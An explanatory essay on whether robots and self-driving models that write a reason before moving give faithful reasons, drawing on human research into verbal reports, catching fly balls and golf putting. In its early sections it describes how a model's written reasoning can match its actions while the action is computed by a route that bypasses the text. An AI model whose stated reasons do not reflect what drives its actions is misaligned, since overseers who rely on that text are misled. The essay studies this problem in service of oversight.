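# Should AI agents be expected to give faithful verbal reasons for fast sensorimotor decisions?

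## Faithful reasons, skill and the layers of control

Some robots and self-driving cars now produce sentences along with their movements. Before such a car turns its wheels, the network that drives it writes a line such as "lane ahead blocked, moving left", and an engineer or a passenger can take the line as the reason for the turn. Anyone who hopes to supervise these machines by reading what they write needs to know whether that is correct. Psychologists have argued over an older form of this question since the early twentieth century, namely how far people can say what produces their own behaviour. Skilled movement is one of the hard cases, because much of it happens faster than anyone can talk.

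In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) describe a car that meets a fallen tree in its lane. The next lane is clear, the line between the lanes is dashed, and the car moves over. A human driver asked why would probably answer "because of the tree". But "why?" could be about at least four things here. The first is the goal, which was to reach an address further down the road. The second is the manoeuvre, or why the car moved over when it could have braked. The third is the cue, meaning whatever in the driver's view or the camera image triggered the movement and determined its timing. The fourth is the correction, or why the wheel stood at eleven degrees at one moment and nine a fifth of a second later. For a robot arm reaching round a box, this last question is about the joints.

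A driver who says she turned "because of the tree" has explained the manoeuvre, but not which visual cue she used to time it or how she corrected the steering. Two drivers can both give that answer truthfully even if one times the turn by how large the trunk looks and the other by how quickly it grows in view. Asking whether an agent can explain "its action" is therefore not very useful, because there may be a true explanation of the manoeuvre even when nobody, including the agent, can explain the steering.

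### Faithful, plausible and useful

A faithful reason is a stated reason that matches what actually produced the action, so changing the cause it names would change the action. If the stated reason for a car's lane change is a tree, that reason is faithful only if the car would have stayed in its lane on the same road without the tree. A plausible reason sounds right to a listener, whether or not it influenced the action. Useful reasoning is text that improves performance at the task. Foutter and colleagues call such reasoning "functional" and treat its usefulness as a separate axis from faithfulness.

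These properties do not always occur together. Training a network to describe roads might improve its obstacle detection and therefore its driving. The descriptions would then be useful, but they would be unfaithful if no particular sentence affected a particular turn of the wheel. Conversely, "I moved left because of the glare on the lens" sounds absurd and does not improve the driving, but it could be true, and it is the sort of reason an inspector would most want to hear.

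To test whether a reason is faithful, researchers change the reasoning text or the scene, hold the rest fixed, and measure whether the action changes. Editing the scene, for example by painting a tree out of the camera image, shows whether the thing named in the text helped cause the manoeuvre, while editing the text shows whether the words themselves did. A human driver's explanation of a swerve a minute later can be perfectly faithful even though it came too late to cause the swerve, and only a change of scene would test it. If a model writes "cyclist ahead" on an empty road and brakes because it wrote that, the stated reason is still not faithful, since no cyclist caused the braking, although a reader does learn what the controller was acting on.

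Checking that the words and the movement agree is a much weaker test than either of these. When the model writes "slow down" and the car slows down, one part of the network may have computed the sentence from the image while another part computed the braking from the same image. On ordinary roads the two will keep matching without the sentence affecting the braking. *Do What You Say* (2025) introduces the term "Embodied Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Gap" for a mismatch between a robot's written plan and the physical outcome of its actions. Because this gap concerns only agreement, closing it completely would not show that the plan had any influence on what the robot did.

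### How a robot writes before it moves

These machines are mostly vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into movement commands. A basic VLA learns from recorded demonstrations, each a sequence of observations paired with the demonstrator's actions, and outputs no text. A reasoning VLA also learns from written plans attached to the demonstrations. *Do What You Say* describes the usual training method, which reduces a weighted sum of the errors on words and actions. When the robot runs, the network writes text, also called a chain of thought, and then produces actions conditioned on it. According to *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), the works that introduced this design presented the text as an interface for oversight that a person could read and edit to correct the robot.

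Write *o* for the observation, *z* for the text and *a* for the action. A reasoning VLA then works like this:

P(z, a | o) = P(z | o) × P(a | z, o)

The network writes text given what it observes, and acts given the text and what it observes. The trouble sits in the last term, where *o* turns up a second time. The action can draw on the text, on the image, or on any mixture of the two, and nothing in the formula fixes the proportions. For the text to be the only route, the image must add nothing once the text is known:

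P(a | z, o) = P(a | z)

Foutter and colleagues state a stricter version in which the text has three stages: a description of the scene, a justification, and a named manoeuvre. Each stage may depend only on the one before it, and the action only on the named manoeuvre. Their causal test is to overwrite one stage and observe the effect. If someone replaces "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car must turn right, even if the image shows a straight road. They also define five agreement checks, including one between the scene and its description and one between the justification and the path driven. Assuming an infallible judge of agreement, they show that any model meeting the causal condition passes all five, so disagreement counts against faithfulness. Agreement does not establish faithfulness, because a model can produce text that agrees with itself, the road and the movement while computing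 the movement by a path that bypasses the text.

Taken literally, the condition is too strict for fast control. The action in their model is a list of waypoints, each with a position along the road, a position across it and a heading. Many such lists fit "Change lane to the left". A car steered using only those words, without the image, would be unsafe because it would have no information about how far away the tree was. The condition is more reasonable when applied separately to each level of control. If *m* is the manoeuvre, a coarse description of the action, one can require P(m | z, o) = P(m | z), so that the image affects the choice of manoeuvre only through the text. The waypoints can still depend directly on the image once *m* is fixed. A written reason could then fully account for the choice of lane without explaining how the car steers.

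### How practice takes the words out

Psychologists divide human knowledge in a similar way, into declarative and procedural. Declarative knowledge consists of facts a person can state, such as the rule that drivers may cross a dashed line. Procedural knowledge is shown in doing a task, and a person may be unable to state it. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, can explain very little of how they do it.

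In Paul Fitts and Michael Posner's classic description, people learn a skill in three stages. In the cognitive stage, the learner attends to each movement and is slow and inaccurate. In the associative stage, accuracy improves and conscious control recedes. In the autonomous stage, the movement runs fast with little conscious effort. The scheme describes these changes but gives no mechanism for them. *C-SMB 2.0*, a recent model of how people learn sequences of key presses, keeps the three stages but describes the original scheme as a loose interpretation of everyday observations and data on aimed movements.

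John Anderson proposed a mechanism in the 1980s. On his account, a beginner holds the instructions for a task as facts and has to look them up and interpret them one at a time, which is slow and goes wrong whenever a fact doesn't come to mind. Practice turns the facts into if-then rules that run without the lookup. Taatgen and Lee (2003), in *Production Compilation*, give an example from a simulated air traffic control task. The beginner has learned that landing a plane requires attending to an area called Hold Level 1, and that Hold Level 1 is at the bottom left of the screen. The beginner applies these facts using three general rules, which fetch the next instruction, fetch the location it mentions, and move the eyes there. With repetition, the rules merge in pairs until only one is left: if you have to land a plane, move your eyes to the bottom left.

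After practice, the rule no longer includes Hold Level 1. When a beginner says she looked at the corner "because that's where Hold Level 1 is", her reason is faithful, since she would have looked elsewhere if she had remembered a different location. After practice she may well give the same answer, and it still correctly describes how she learned to look there. But if the account is right, changing the remembered location would no longer change where she looks, so her answer would be plausible but no longer faithful.

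Their other example is worse for the expert. Someone successfully lands a DC-10 on the short runway, and the memory becomes a rule that DC-10s go on the short runway. The task allows this only in some weather and runway conditions. An operator following this rule could explain a landing by citing the good weather, and any listener who knew the regulations would accept the explanation, though the weather had no part in the decision.

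It is unclear how far to trust this mechanism. Taatgen and Lee report that Anderson dropped the original version because it lacked empirical evidence and gave his simulations too many chances to learn faulty rules. The merging of steps described above belongs to a later, more constrained replacement. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) put more weight on worked examples, which learners at first recall and copy and later no longer consult. Not every skill begins as a set of facts the learner can state, since people with amnesia have learned motor skills while unable to recollect the sessions in which they learned them. Of these cases, theirs may be the closest to a VLA, which learns its movements directly from recordings of movement. A human expert's stated reason at least sometimes describes what used to guide the movement, but if a network learned its words and its movements side by side,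 the reasons it gives need not describe anything that ever guided its movements.

### Two positions on verbal reports

Suppose someone simply asks the driver. Two papers, published three years apart in the same journal, still set out the main positions on how much the answer is worth.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people mostly explain their own behaviour by reporting whichever cause seems most plausible, based on theories they share with those around them, rather than by introspection. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, all identical. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked.

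They also relied on a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold both at once, and told his subjects to tie the ends together. When they were stuck, he set one cord swinging, as if by accident. Subjects typically tied a weight to a cord and made a pendulum within 45 seconds. Even under persistent questioning, fewer than a third said the swinging cord had helped. Some subjects had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he knew to be worthless, and all of them credited that hint.

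The clearest evidence comes from a study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows that compared people's explanations of their own judgments with outsiders' guesses. Women read a job applicant's file in which the experimenters varied five facts, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They rated her on four qualities and said how each fact had influenced them. Other women, who never saw a file, guessed how such facts would influence a person. For likeability, the readers' reports correlated at −0.31 with the facts' true effects, so they were no guide to what had influenced them. For intelligence, the correlation was 0.94, but the outsiders' guesses reached 0.98, and the two groups gave similar answers on all four ratings. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is no evidence of self-knowledge unless it is more accurate than an observer's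 guess. They acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that their studies could not show that people are never able to report such influences.

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied with a theory of when reports should be good. People can report what they attended to while it is still in short-term memory, plus whatever part of it they later retrieve from long-term memory. They have to infer anything else, and many of the questions in the earlier studies required such inference. A person asked why he took more electric shock than average cannot remember the answer, because he never compared himself with the average. Ericsson and Simon also noted that the subjects in Maier's study who did not report the hint were those who described the solution as arriving in one step, and that everyone who described several steps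 did report it.

Their evidence is strong for reports made during a task. In one card-sorting experiment, subjects stated their rule before placing each card, and the placement matched the rule on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. This agreement between words and action has the weakness already described, but sorting cards by a rule is slow and deliberate, so the stated rule probably played some part in it.

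Ericsson and Simon were explicit that the theory implies people can report little about fast movement. Recognising a familiar object may take only 50 to 100 milliseconds and leaves only the result in short-term memory. Each step of association from one thought to another takes at least several hundred milliseconds. Short-term memory keeps a record of thinking only down to steps of a second or two, and in movement people normally have access only to some higher-level results. Practice makes a process roughly ten times faster and removes its intermediate steps from memory, so a novice may be able to report steps that an expert cannot.

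Applied to the driver and the tree, the two positions come out as follows.

| Level | A likely answer | Nisbett and Wilson | Ericsson and Simon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | "I was driving to work" | Reliable; people know their own plans | Reliable if the driver had the goal in mind |
| Manoeuvre | "There was a tree in my lane" | Usually right, because the common theory is right; a bystander would say the same | Reliable for options the driver actually considered; otherwise an inference |
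| Cue | "I could see how close it was" | A guess from common theory | Out of reach; recognition leaves only its result |
| Correction | "I just steered" | No access | Out of reach; automatic |

The dispute is narrower than its reputation suggests. Both sides expect little of verbal reports about the two lower levels of control, and Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people know what they were attending to and intending. That leaves the manoeuvre, where a driver's ability to give faithful reasons depends on how much time she had. A driver who saw the tree from two hundred metres, thought of braking and decided against it because of the lorry behind can report something no bystander could guess. A driver who swerved half a second after the tree came into view had time to recognise it and perhaps take one further step of thought. If she says that she checked the left lane, judged the braking distance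 and chose to go round, she is reporting more than she can have attended to.

Her first few words, "there was a tree", are still faithful. A reason drawn from common theory is true whenever that theory fits, as it will in most driving. It fails when the cause was something nobody would think of, and those are the cases for which an investigator needs testimony. The observer control can be applied to machines fairly directly. One could show a second model only the images and the car's path, ask it for a reason, and compare its answer with the driving model's. If they matched, the driving model's reason could still be true, but its plausibility would not be evidence of how it was produced.

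Drivers commonly hold a false belief about how they change lanes, but it does them no harm while they can see the road. To change lanes, a driver turns the wheel one way and then back past the centre, or the car will run off at an angle. Drivers do this every day, but those in a simulator left out the second half when experimenters took away the view of the road. When asked to act out the steering for a lane change, drivers made much the same movement as for turning a corner. Researchers' theories about which visual cue drivers use have not fared much better. One candidate is optic flow, the streaming of the whole visual scene past a moving observer. In *When flow is not enough*, Xu and Wallis (2018) gave drivers a flow field to steer by, and the drivers made the same error.

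## Catching a ball: people cannot say which cue guides them

Researchers still disagree about which cue drivers steer by, so nobody can check a driver's account of it. They know much more about how people catch a ball. In Discover's *Catcher of the Fly*, a journalist asked professional baseball outfielders how they do it. David Segui answered, "Beats me." Another player, Butler, said, "You just get a sense of where it's going to fall."

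Segui's answer is hard to fault. Butler's implies a mechanism, in which a fielder works out where the ball will land and goes there. In a study reported by Brown University (2010), researchers had volunteers chase fly balls in virtual reality and concluded that prediction has little to do with catching. They favoured an explanation that goes back to the physicist Seville Chapman, who showed in 1968 that a fielder could reach the ball without knowing where it would land, by running so that his gaze rises in a particular way.

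### The gaze-angle rule

Let *a* be the angle between the horizontal and the line from the observer's eye to the ball. Someone throws a ball from eye height with horizontal speed *v*, and it comes down exactly at the observer's eye after a time *T*. Ignoring air resistance, the ball's height above eye level at time *t* depends only on gravity, *g*, and the time left:

height = ½ g t (T − t)

The ball closes the horizontal gap at a steady speed, so the distance still to go is

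distance = v (T − t)

The tangent of the gaze angle equals the height divided by the distance. The factor (T − t) cancels, which leaves

tan a = g t / 2v

So the tangent rises at a constant rate, g / 2v, from the throw to the catch.

A ball thrown at 45 degrees from 8 metres away must travel horizontally at 6.26 metres per second to reach an observer's eyes. The flight takes 1.28 seconds, and the tangent of the observer's gaze angle rises by 0.78 every second. At the top of its flight, the ball is 2 metres above eye level and 4 metres away horizontally, so the observer is looking up at 27 degrees. As the ball falls those 2 metres, the observer's gaze rises another 18 degrees, to 45, because the ball is getting closer as well as lower. Many people assume instead that gaze must come down with the ball.

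For a ball that returns to eye height at some other distance *L* from the thrower, with the observer standing at distance *D*, the formula gains a fraction:

tan a = (g t / 2v) × (L − vt) / (D − vt)

When L equals D, the fraction is 1. If the ball falls short, the fraction shrinks to zero, so gaze rises and then comes down. If the ball goes overhead, the fraction grows without limit and gaze climbs faster and faster. Here are the gaze angles for three 45-degree throws from 8 metres. One returns to eye height 2 metres in front of the observer, and another does so 2 metres behind.

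| Time since the throw | Falls short | Arrives at the eyes | Goes overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 9° | 11° | 13° |
| 0.50 s | 16° | 21° | 27° |
| 0.75 s | 18° | 30° | 42° |
| 1.00 s | 11° | 38° | 65° |
| On reaching eye height or passing overhead | 0° (at 1.11 s) | 45° (at 1.28 s) | 90° (at 1.14 s) |

A running fielder can use the same geometry. If he runs at a steady speed that gets him to the ball on time, the gap between him and the ball again closes steadily to nothing, and the tangent rises at a constant rate. If the tangent starts to rise more slowly while he is running forwards, he should speed up, and if it starts to rise faster, he should slow down. If he is running backwards, he should do the opposite. Researchers call this strategy optic acceleration cancellation.

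Air resistance can shorten the flight of a well-hit baseball by up to 40 per cent, so it was not obvious that Chapman's result applied to real balls. McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, filmed six skilled catchers while a machine 45 metres away fired balls that landed up to about 10 metres in front of or behind them. The catchers ran at whatever speed kept the tangent of the ball's elevation angle rising at a near-constant rate. They ran more slowly when the ball went higher and stayed in the air longer, and they were still moving when they caught it unless they had only a metre or two to cover. They presumably did not know where the ball would land, or they would have run there and waited.

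Film can show that the running fits the rule, but not that the gaze angle causes the running. McLeod, Reed and colleagues tested this in *How soccer players head the ball* by altering the ball's flight. Two amateur footballers in virtual-reality headsets tried to head a ball coming straight at them. On half the trials the ball switched in mid-flight to a straight path, which would hold the gaze angle still for a player who carried on as he was. The ball still reached the same place at the same moment, so carrying on was the right thing to do. Instead, about 300 milliseconds after the switch, the players accelerated forwards, as the rule predicts. One player's success rate dropped from 75 to 66 per cent and the other's from 74 to 57. In a second experiment, four players moved backwards when the gaze angle suddenly changed faster and forwards when it suddenly changed more slowly, although they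 needed to do neither. These are very few people, but each of the first two completed 480 trials.

### What catchers say they do

In *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010) asked people about the cue that guides them when they catch a ball. They ran three experiments and gave participants more help in each successive one.

Researchers first asked eighteen people who considered themselves better than average at ball games to imagine a ball coming from 20 metres away and explain how they would know whether to stay put, run in or run back. Only one, a physics graduate student, mentioned the angle of gaze. He worked it out on the spot, misdescribed how catchers use it, and said he had never thought of it before. Some of the others credited "experience", no doubt correctly, but couldn't say what it had taught them. The rest said they watched for the top of the flight.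 They would stay put if it came halfway between the thrower and themselves, run in if it came nearer the thrower, and run back if it came nearer to them.

This reason is plausible but cannot be faithful. Fielders set off in the right direction before the ball reaches its highest point. Someone facing the ball also can't tell when it gets there, because their gaze keeps rising smoothly through that moment. Even if fielders could see the top, using it would mislead them, because air resistance makes the flight asymmetrical. Reed and colleagues suspect that people were picturing a throw from the side, where the top is obvious. Nisbett and Wilson would have expected this sort of answer, which any spectator could have given.

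In the second experiment the researchers explained the cue, the angle of gaze, to 24 students, using a rising rocket and a descending parachutist as examples. They then asked how the angle would change during a gentle throw from 8 metres. The students described five cases: a ball that fell short, one they caught at knee height, one they caught in front of their eyes, one they caught high above their heads, and one that flew over. A fully accurate description scored 1 and a partly accurate one 0.5. Average accuracy ranged from 98 per cent down to 28 per cent, and was lowest for the ball caught in front of the eyes, which gives the pattern of gaze that a catcher's running is supposed to produce. For this catch, most students thought their gaze would go up and then down, and a third thought it would do so symmetrically. They were about as confident of this as of their correct answers. The seven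 who played at university or regional level did no better than the rest.

Three judges marked the descriptions, and their reported coefficient of agreement was low (0.21, where 1 is perfect), so I would not rely on the exact percentages. But the marking is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

The good scores on the other throws may not show real knowledge either. Someone who believes that gaze simply follows the ball will say "up and then down" for a ball that falls short, and will happen to be right. Reed and colleagues think one false theory could have produced all the answers, which would explain why confidence hardly varied. If so, a catcher could describe her gaze correctly on most throws without access to the cue that guides her.

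In the third experiment, nine students caught real balls. They first chose from seven descriptions of how their gaze would change, such as "up at a decreasing rate" or "up and then down". They were then told to concentrate on their gaze during 20 throws from 8 metres, and they chose again immediately after each throw. A camera filmed the ball and the catcher's eyes at 25 frames a second. In the film of each student's catch closest to eye level, gaze rose throughout at a decreasing rate. One of the nine students chose that description. Six said their gaze had gone up and then stayed constant, and two said it had gone up and then dropped dramatically at the last moment.

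Some of these mistakes are worse than others. In the 8-metre example, gaze climbs 11 degrees in the first quarter of a second and only about 6 in the last, so "up and then constant" is nearly right. Reed and colleagues reply that catchers in earlier work controlled the rise at angles above 50 degrees, well beyond the 35 or so that these students reached, so the change must be detectable. But that shows only that the system moving the legs can detect it, and the dispute is about whether the person can notice it. The two who reported a drop are better evidence, although a ball caught slightly below the eyes does drop in view at the very end, and the measurements stop 40 milliseconds before the catch.

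### Whether the test was fair

Psychologists had already argued about how to show that someone has knowledge they cannot report. Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, reviewed many experiments on learning without awareness and found none convincing. People who could not state the experimenter's rule had often learned something else, such as fragments of the examples, which the experimenters had not asked about. An experiment meant to show unreportable knowledge must therefore meet two criteria. The information criterion requires that what people fail to report is what controls their behaviour. The sensitivity criterion requires that the experimenter has done everything reasonable to get them to report it.

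Sensitivity is easier to assess because the experiments varied it. For the ball caught in front of the eyes, average accuracy was 0.28 when students described an imagined catch in their own words, 0.44 when they chose from a list, and 0.53 when they chose straight after a catch. Neither increase was statistically significant by itself, and the total increase fell just short of significance (p = 0.051). Reed and colleagues concede that this partly vindicates Shanks and St. John. Better questioning probably does elicit somewhat more knowledge, but it did not elicit very much here. The usual explanation, that people half know the answer but lack the confidence to give it, doesn't fit people who confidently give a wrong answer.

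The information criterion is harder. The best-known rival to the gaze-angle rule is the linear optical trajectory theory, which McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser (1995) proposed in *How Baseball Outfielders Determine Where to Run to Catch Fly Balls*. They doubted that people judge acceleration well enough to cancel it, and suggested that a fielder runs so that the ball appears to move in a straight line, with its vertical angle growing in proportion to its sideways angle. When McLeod and colleagues sent virtual footballs to one side of their four players, most of the balls' apparent paths were not straight. A ball coming straight at the catcher also has almost no sideways angle, so the theory offers no alternative cue for the throws Reed and colleagues used.

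Brouwer, Brenner and Smeets (2002) cast doubt on acceleration as the cue, calculating that in about half of trials catchers had already started to run before it was large enough to see. Zaal, Bongers and colleagues (2012) removed most of this objection in *Base on balls for the Chapman strategy* by including air resistance in the calculation. The acceleration was then visible in time on 78 per cent of trials, or 88 per cent with a slightly lower threshold taken from other work.

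*The predictive outfielder* (Aguado and López-Moliner, 2025) later posed a more serious challenge. It analysed how 11 people ran after virtual balls under gravity that was normal, 10 per cent stronger or 10 per cent weaker. Gravity altered their paths in ways that the gaze-angle rule could not reproduce, even with extra adjustable parameters. A model that continually predicts where and when the ball will land did better. The two make almost the same predictions under normal gravity, so earlier experiments had not separated them. The participants never saw the last tenth of the flight and got no feedback, and both may have encouraged them to predict. Still, Reed and colleagues had relied on their rule being the only theory available for balls coming head on, and the predictive model is now an alternative.

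Under both the gaze-angle rule and the predictive model, the students were wrong about something that affects their running, because the predictive model also uses the speed at which the gaze angle changes, along with the ball's apparent size. The story about the top of the flight is also false under both. Whether Butler was wrong depends on which account is right. If fielders follow the gaze-angle rule, they have no sense of where the ball will fall until they get there, and he was wrong. If they continually predict the landing point, he may have been roughly right. Neither he nor anyone listening to him can tell which they do.

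Reed and colleagues anticipated that some other variable might guide catchers, but argued that people who consciously knew that variable could easily have worked out from it what their gaze was doing. That seems doubtful, because someone might consciously know where a ball will land and still be unable to say how the tangent of an angle changes on the way, which took a physicist to derive. Their result is solid evidence about what people know of their gaze, but slightly weaker evidence that people are unaware of whatever guides them.

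### What catchers get right

Catchers know that they were trying to catch the ball and which way they ran. "I ran in because it was dropping short" is a faithful reason, because on a longer throw the same catcher would have stayed put or gone back. She goes wrong only if she adds how she could tell it was dropping short. Reed and colleagues likewise distinguish the goal of an action from its moment-to-moment control. They compare catching with making a pot of tea, which people manage without being aware of how vision guides each movement.

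A fielder's false belief that her gaze rises and then falls does no harm as long as it doesn't affect how she runs. Anyone who ran so that their gaze did this would never catch a ball arriving at eye level. People who hold this belief catch such balls all the time, so it cannot be what guides them.

Shanks and St. John answered examples of this kind by suggesting, in a discussion of grammar, that a rule might be stored in the connection weights of a neural network. Nobody could be expected to report such a rule, so failing to report it proves little. Reed and colleagues accept that catching probably works this way. In 2003 McLeod and Maass bred simulated networks that took the changing gaze angle as input and produced running as output, keeping the ones that got closest to the ball. After about 50 generations the networks ran so that the gaze angle rose at a decreasing rate, although they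 contained no instruction to do so. But anyone can say whether they are looking up or down, and the students were wrong about this input to the rule.

The researchers could judge whether those answers were right only because they had learned how catching works without asking catchers. Chapman's geometry gave them a candidate rule, film showed that people's running fitted it, and altering the ball's flight in mid-air showed that the gaze angle affected where people ran. If the researchers had only had the interviews, the explanation about the top of the flight would have looked like a discovery, because several people gave it independently and it referred to something that happens on every throw.

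## Golf putting: what talking and self-monitoring do to a skill

A fielder can hold a false theory of catching and still catch the ball, because the theory plays no part in her running. But golfers often try to use what they know about the stroke while making it. Putting is convenient for studying what happens when they do, because the ball lies still, the player chooses when to start, and an experimenter can score the result with a tape measure. Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr published four experiments on it in 2001, and Beilock reprinted them with her doctoral thesis in *When Performance Fails* (2003).

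### What golfers remember of a putt

The first experiment had three groups of 16 people: members of a college golf team, athletes from other sports, and students who were new to golf. They putted repeatedly from one spot and wrote down the steps in a typical putt. After the 70th putt, Beilock and Carr unexpectedly asked them to describe the steps in the putt they had just taken.

In the second experiment, 72 people putted from nine spots. Half were novices, and half had spent at least two years on a high-school golf team. Half of each group used a normal putter, and the rest used a "funny putter" with an S-shaped shaft and odd weighting.

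| Group | Steps in a typical putt | Steps in the last putt |
|---|---|---|
| New to golf, first experiment | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| College golf team, first experiment | 8.4 | 5.6 |
| Novices, normal putter | 6.7 | 9.3 |
| Novices, bent putter | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| Experienced, normal putter | 8.8 | 7.1 |
| Experienced, bent putter | 10.3 | 11.9 |

The golf team knew more about putting in general than students new to golf, but remembered less about the particular putt. Much of their extra knowledge concerned judging a putt before hitting it, for example by reading the green from behind the ball. Golfers no longer needed to do this after 69 putts from the same spot, so Beilock and Carr excluded these steps from the comparison, and the pattern remained. The team also recalled fewer details of the movement, 3.6 on average against the students' 5.9. Beilock and Carr call this "expertise-induced amnesia" and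 argue that a practised stroke runs without step-by-step attention and so leaves little in memory to report, much as Ericsson and Simon's theory would predict.

The bent putter makes this explanation more convincing. Experienced golfers who used it knew as much about golf as those with normal putters, but they had to attend to the stroke, and they recalled almost five more steps. They also putted less accurately, while novices putted about equally badly with either club. When Beilock and Carr told everyone to watch their next putt closely, the experienced golfers with normal putters recalled 8.6 steps, up from 7.1. Those with bent putters recalled about as many as before, presumably because they had already been watching closely.

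However, Beilock and Carr counted the steps golfers described without checking whether they had happened. A student who writes "knees not locked" may be remembering her knees or describing how people are supposed to stand. In *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson object that asking for enough detail to let a friend repeat the putt encouraged golfers to explain rather than remember. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how much experts attend to their strokes than about whether the novices' longer accounts were faithful.

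### Choking, and practising in front of a camera

Choking means performing below one's skill level when good performance matters most. According to the distraction theory, pressure causes worries that take attention away from the task. According to the explicit monitoring theory, as described by DeCaro, Thomas and colleagues (2011), pressure instead makes people self-conscious about performing correctly, so they attend to each step of the movement and disrupt a process that normally runs outside awareness. One proposed mechanism is that attention breaks a practised routine back into separate pieces. The player then has to start each one separately, which takes longer and creates more chances for error.

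In their third experiment, Beilock and Carr tried to separate the theories by getting people used to either distraction or being watched. They gave 54 beginners 270 practice putts each. A third practised normally. Another third listened to recorded words while they putted and repeated the word "cognition" whenever they heard it. The rest putted in front of a video camera after being told that golf teachers and coaches would study the film. Everyone then took 18 ordinary putts, followed by 18 for money. Each player could win $5 by improving 20 per cent, but only if a partner improved as well, and the experimenter said the partner already had.

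With money at stake, the people who had practised normally or with distraction putted worse than they had just before. Those who had practised on camera putted slightly better, though the improvement was not statistically significant. Practising with distraction did not protect people from choking, as it should have if distraction were the cause.

Another 54 people went through the same three kinds of training in alphabet arithmetic, which means checking equations such as A + 2 = C by counting through the alphabet. None of the groups choked. Under pressure, all three got about 95 per cent of the answers right and answered faster. Beilock and Carr argue that practice replaces the counting with a memory of the answer, which the person still has to bring to mind, so there is no long automatic routine for attention to disrupt.

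In the fourth experiment, 32 beginners putted under pressure twice. After 27 practice putts, the prospect of money improved everyone's putting. After another 225, people who had trained with distraction got worse under pressure, while those who had trained on camera improved again. This fits the idea that attending to the steps of a putt helps until the steps have merged.

These putters had taken only about 300 putts in their lives, so the experiment shows choking in practised beginners rather than experts. It is also unclear why filming helped. In Scientific American's *Athletes Can Train to Avoid Choking under Pressure*, Beilock suggests that attending to performance from the start of learning may protect people from choking. Alternatively, the camera may simply have got them used to being watched, which would help under almost any theory of choking.

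Beilock's thesis also contains evidence for the distraction theory in tasks that rely on working memory. When 20 students solved unfamiliar problems in modular arithmetic, which deals with remainders, pressure cut their accuracy on the hardest ones from 91 to 73 per cent. Once they had practised enough to recall the answers directly, pressure no longer hurt their accuracy. On this view, explaining an action could interfere with it in two ways, by using up the working memory needed for a difficult choice or by drawing attention to a movement that goes better without attention.

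In *Putting Pressure on Theories of Choking*, Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain doubt that the putting experiments rule out distraction as a cause of choking. They argue that a list of irrelevant words has no emotional significance, so a golfer who can ignore it may still be unable to ignore the prospect of an embarrassing failure. They also describe a result from DeCaro and colleagues that is hard to reconcile with Beilock and Carr's. In Beilock and Carr's work, a cash prize made golfers choke at putting, which is supposed to depend on procedural memory. When DeCaro and colleagues offered a cash prize on similar terms, it harmed performance on a task that depends on working memory but not on tasks thought to depend on procedural memory.

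### Telling people what to attend to

A more direct approach is to tell people where to put their attention, without adding pressure. For *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive* (2002), Beilock, Carr and colleagues asked 21 experienced golfers to say "stop" at the exact moment the club finished its swing. In another set of putts, the same golfers listened to tones and said "tone" when they heard a particular one. Their balls stopped an average of 19.4 centimetres from the target when they attended to the club, 13.7 centimetres when they listened to the tones, and 15.1 centimetres in ordinary practice.

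The researchers then had ten novice and ten experienced footballers, all right-footed, dribble a ball round six cones. In the condition that drew attention to the movement, a player who heard a tone had to say which side of the foot had last touched the ball. In the other condition, players listened for the word "thorn". These were the average times in seconds:

| Player and foot | Attending to the foot | Listening for a word |
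|---|---|---|
| Novice, right | 8.8 | 9.7 |
| Novice, left | 9.3 | 10.5 |
| Experienced, right | 8.4 | 6.6 |
| Experienced, left | 7.0 | 8.2 |

Attention to the foot helped novices dribble with either foot. It helped experienced players with the left foot but hurt them with the right, so much that they dribbled faster with the left, their worse foot. The groups were small, but the same ten people produced both results, so differences between players are unlikely to explain the reversal. Practice at the particular movement seems to matter more than expertise in the sport. Attention to the hands also disrupts skilled typing.

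Rob Gray's baseball experiment, which Christensen and colleagues summarise, comes closer to showing what happens under pressure. Expert batters swung at a simulated ball and, when they heard a tone, said whether the bat was moving up or down. Under pressure they batted worse but answered this question more accurately, while their judgements about an irrelevant tone did not change. An investigator who questioned them might therefore get a more accurate description of a bad swing than of a normal one.

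Arsal and colleagues point out that in these studies the experimenter chooses what the player attends to. Golfers rarely putt by noticing when the club comes to rest, for example. When John Toner and Aidan Moran let expert golfers correct a flaw in their own technique, the golfers putted as well as before. Attention may do the most harm when it falls on something the player would not normally use.

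### Describing the putt afterwards

In 2008, Kristin Flegal and Michael Anderson tested whether talking about a putting stroke afterwards could do harm. *Novice motor performance* (Chauvel, Maquestiaux and colleagues, 2012) describes the experiment. The 80 golfers were in two groups of 40, one averaging about 55 strokes over nine holes and the other about 43, where par is usually around 36. Each golfer practised a 183-centimetre putt until they holed three in a row. Half of each group then spent five minutes describing what they remembered of the putting, while the other half did an unrelated verbal task. Everyone then putted until they had again holed three in a row.

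The better golfers needed about twice as many putts if they had described their putting, but describing it made no significant difference to the weaker golfers. The University of Michigan's *Overthinking and motor skills* reports that it helped the weaker golfers, while the University of St Andrews' *Putting off the perfect putt?* quotes Anderson saying only that it may have helped them a little. The weaker golfers had played for about six years, although the press material calls them novices, and the better golfers were below professional standard.

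Flegal and Anderson's explanation draws on verbal overshadowing, which Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported in 1990. They found that people who described a face they had seen were then worse at recognising it. A description captures the parts of a memory that are easy to put into words, such as a large nose, and can interfere with parts that are not, such as how the features fit together. The effect seems to occur only when people's perceptual skill exceeds their ability to describe what they perceive. Describing a wine made drinkers of intermediate skill worse at recognising it later, but not novices, who had little skill of either sort, or experts, who had plenty of both. Anderson used this to explain why top professionals might escape harm, since they have years of practice at talking about their golf.

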